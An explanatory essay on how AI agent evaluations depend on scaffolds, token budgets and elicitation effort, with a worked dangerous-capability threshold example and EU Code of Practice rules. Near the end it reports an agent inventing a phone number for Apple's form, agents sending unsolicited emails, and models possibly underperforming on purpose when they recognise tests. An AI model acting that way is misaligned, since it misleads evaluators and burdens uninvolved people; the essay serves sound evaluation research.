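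A test can cause confusion if nobody says which claim it supports. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give the example of an Anthropic experiment in which agents built a C compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw software well below professional standards. The experiment was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a precise specification, but weaker evidence that the compiler was fit for use.

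### What to record

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort, sampling settings and the service that runs it |
| Scaffold | Version, prompts, subagents, and rules for retrying and stopping |
| Tools | Which tools the model has, how the scaffold describes them, and what errors they return |
| Permissions | What the agent may read, change, send or buy, and which actions need human approval |
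| Memory | What the scaffold keeps, summarises and deletes, including private reasoning |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and the number of attempts |
| Environment | Starting state, internet access, and any people or other agents involved |
| Scoring | What counts as success, who judges it, and how the evaluator treats cheating, crashes and human help |

Most of these items appear on the Harness Card, a form that Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish with every agent score. They also want developers to report which logs the evaluator kept and whether an outsider could use them to investigate a failure.

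Small details belong on the form because their effects can look like failures of the model. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffolds in which the model writes its tool calls as text. If the model adds a stray comma, a strict scaffold records a failed call, while a tolerant one repairs the call and continues. Similarly, one company's service may run a prompt that another's content filter rejects.

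No form can cover every such detail, so evaluators also have to read the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that the original evaluations of τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, brought out only about half of the agents' capability. Some models that passed the same tasks five times in a row would probably still fail badly with hostile users.

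### Disclosure, standardisation and open-world tests

When evaluators disclose their scaffolds, readers can see that two scores came from different scaffolds, but not how much of the difference in scores the scaffolds caused. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept comparisons between models only under one of two protocols. In a *locked* protocol, every model runs in the same scaffold, and the ranking holds for that scaffold alone. In a *factorial* protocol, every model runs in every scaffold, so the evaluator can separate the effects of the model, the scaffold and their interaction. The smallest factorial protocol has two models and two scaffolds.

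Zhu and colleagues go further and want all comparisons between models to use one shared framework. They liken it to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare wings under identical conditions even though it does not reproduce real flight. The framework would standardize how a scaffold builds prompts, stores memory and handles tool calls, and require environments that evaluators can reset exactly. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. Evaluators would compare scores only within the same numbered version of the framework.

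Zhu and colleagues suggest smolagents, an open-source program, as a reference scaffold. The HAL leaderboard already bases its general-purpose scaffold on smolagents, but that scaffold can greatly understate what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a set of software repairs in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for such work, but only 34 percent in HAL's general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent. The two models ranked in the same order in both scaffolds.

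Zhu and colleagues accept that a controlled test is less realistic, but they compare it to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. This argument is doubtful for agents. GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have looked far weaker on ARC-AGI-3 if ARC Prize had used only its Standard harness. Zhang and colleagues accept a locked scaffold as one valid option but object to making it the only one, because the design choices in any standard scaffold suit some models better than others.

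Kapoor and colleagues give up much of this control to test agents on long, messy real-world tasks. An *open-world evaluation* uses a few such tasks instead of a large benchmark. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the capability being tested, and the evaluator studies the logs instead of relying on a single score.

Their first evaluation asked Claude Opus 4.6, in a scaffold called OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login details it already had. An automated benchmark might have counted any of these obstacles as a failure.

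The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. A test that checked only whether the app was published would have missed this fabrication.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations cannot rank models cleanly, because repeated runs of one agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is above 5 percent. Such a test is most useful as an early warning that a task has become possible for an agent.

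### Choosing a scaffold

A standard scaffold lets evaluators compare models with little effort, while the developer's own scaffold is a better guide to what customers will get. Zhu and colleagues would not use a developer's scaffold to compare models from different companies, because a company tunes its scaffold to its own model. A competitor's score in that scaffold would partly reflect how well its model works with software made for another.

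An attacker can use any scaffold, so an evaluator testing for a dangerous capability should look for the best scaffold that a team can find within a set effort, such as three engineers working for a month with $50,000 of computing. Stating the effort lets readers compare it with the effort an attacker could make. If the team also publishes its best score after each week, readers can see whether the score was still rising when the search stopped.

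The team should develop its scaffolds on one set of tasks and report scores on another. Otherwise it may build part of the solution into the scaffold, a problem ARC Prize ran into in its early trial.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The developer has two models, A and B. A scores 58 percent on written questions about hacking, and B scores 44 percent. The developer then tests both on 200 practical tasks, with five attempts at each, using three scaffolds and two token budgets. The numbers in this example are invented.

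| Scaffold | A, 2 million tokens | A, 20 million tokens | B, 2 million tokens | B, 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Developer's own | 38% | 44% | 34% | 52% |
| Best found | 40% | 46% | 38% | 60% |

If the developer applies the 50 percent threshold to the written scores, only A needs safeguards. If it averages each model's six practical scores, both models get 39 percent and neither needs safeguards. If it uses each model's highest practical score, A gets 46 percent and B gets 60, so only B needs safeguards.

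The highest score is the right one for this decision because an attacker can choose the scaffold and budget that work best. The average depends on which scaffolds the developer happened to test, so adding a very poor one would lower both averages without making either model less dangerous. An average weighted by how often customers use each combination is more useful for estimating how well a model serves them.

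The token budget also affects which model looks more dangerous. With 2 million tokens, A beats B in every scaffold, but with 20 million, B beats A in two of the three. A developer who tested only the smaller budget to save money would have wrongly judged A to be the more dangerous model.

A's 46 percent is only the best result so far, so the developer needs a margin for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. One way to estimate it is to take earlier models and retest them in the best scaffolds available a year after their release. It helps to measure the gains in *odds*, the success rate divided by the failure rate, because percentage points understate the gains of strong models. If a better scaffold multiplies the odds by $k$, a success rate of $p$ becomes

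$$p' = \frac{kp}{1-p+kp}.$$

Suppose five earlier models' odds of success rose by factors of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6. A would reach the threshold if its odds rose by a factor of about 1.17, and four of the five earlier models gained more than that. An increase by the largest factor, 1.6, would raise A's success rate to about 58 percent. A cautious developer would therefore give A the safeguards too.

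The developer should choose the margin before seeing A's results, so that it cannot pick one that gives a convenient answer. Five earlier models are a small sample, and a new type of scaffold could bring a larger gain than any of them had. If the developer keeps control of A, it can retest A after a year and change the safeguards. Publishing the weights removes that option, so the developer would then need a larger margin.

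### What current rules ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already requires parts of this approach. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

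The chapter applies to models rather than the products built on them, but companies must still consider the software that may surround a model. They must test models with state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools and computing power, or by fine-tuning the model. The elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and it must also match the model's expected use, including the scaffold and tools it is likely to have. A standard scaffold alone would therefore rarely be enough.

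Companies must also add a safety margin for possible under-elicitation, but the Code does not say how large it should be. They have to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

It is hard to know which attackers and uses to match. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly when a model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the systems around it.

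Under one exception in the Code, a company can skip independent outside evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and the company must have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk. A riskier model could still qualify if it benefits more than the earlier one from acting in an environment, because lightweight benchmarks can miss that difference, as the one-step puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 did.

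The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it and, in serious cases, ask the company to withdraw it. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions.

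Developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and control risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer and is based mainly on the Code. A later version from METR (2025) has the developer define when to run light and full evaluations, use state-of-the-art elicitation and include safety margins. Companies' reports vary in what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the Code's elicitation requirements. According to one entry, a developer used flexible token limits in its hacking tests.

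### When to test again

Under the Code, a company must update its risk report if it has good reason to think that a change has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include new tools, more computing power and new ways of building the model into products. If the company deliberately makes such a change to the model, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

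The word "materially" leaves room for judgement. A practical rule is to test again when a change lets the agent do, see or remember something it could not before, or work for much longer. Allowing an agent to send the emails it drafts would qualify, even though the model and the text of the emails stay the same. Raising B's budget in the worked example would also qualify, because B's score in the developer's own scaffold rises from 34 to 52 percent when the limit goes from 2 million to 20 million tokens.

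The new test can be short at first. When adding a tool, an evaluator can put the tool's description into fixed prompts and inspect the calls the model proposes without running them. A short test is also worthwhile when the scaffold's instructions change, since one added instruction raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful agent tasks from 48.9 to 82.6 percent. A full coupled evaluation is necessary if the short test shows a worrying change, or if the risk depends on how the environment responds.

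### Price and noise

Costs vary widely. Zhang and colleagues report that their grid of three models and three scaffolds cost about $216. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on the iPhone app. Building and submitting it cost only $25, and almost all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. The C compiler cost about $20,000, so few evaluators could afford to repeat that experiment often enough to estimate a success rate.

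Detecting interaction effects, such as one model gaining more than another from a new scaffold, requires especially large samples. This comparison uses four scores, and chance affects all of them. With 100 independent attempts for each score and success rates near 50 percent, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between the two gains has a standard error of 10. The gains would have to differ by about 20 points to stand out clearly from chance. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 400 attempts for each score.

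Choosing the highest score also biases the result upward. If six combinations all had a true success rate of 46 percent and the evaluator tried each 100 times, the best would score about 52 percent on average. With 1,000 attempts each, as in the worked example, it would score about 48 percent. The evaluator can remove this bias by running the winning combination again and reporting only the new result.

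### Realism, test awareness and harm

Scores are hard to compare over time when the environment changes. Zhu and colleagues cite a re-examination of BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, which found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. Testing on a saved copy of the web solves that problem but can't measure how an agent copes when a site changes during the task. Approval by a real service is also an imperfect measure of an agent's work. Apple approved the breathing app even though its sound switch did nothing.

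Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being tested. They argue that this matters less for capability than for propensity, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was in a test. This argument applies only to successes, because an agent that fails may have held back on purpose. That is why the Code requires companies to minimise the risk of deception during tests. Their agent also knew that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to invent the phone number instead of asking for one.

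Tests in live environments can affect people who never agreed to take part. In AI Village, a project where several agents pursue open-ended goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues ran their agent on an isolated virtual computer, checked on it daily and required human approval before the app went public. They ended their two rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and told Apple about their findings four weeks before publishing them. Their daily checks missed the invented phone number, so they also recommend having a second agent watch the first and flag problems as they occur.

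Such precautions change the agent's permissions, so the published description of the test should include them. If a person approves every email before it goes out, the test cannot show what the agent would send unsupervised.
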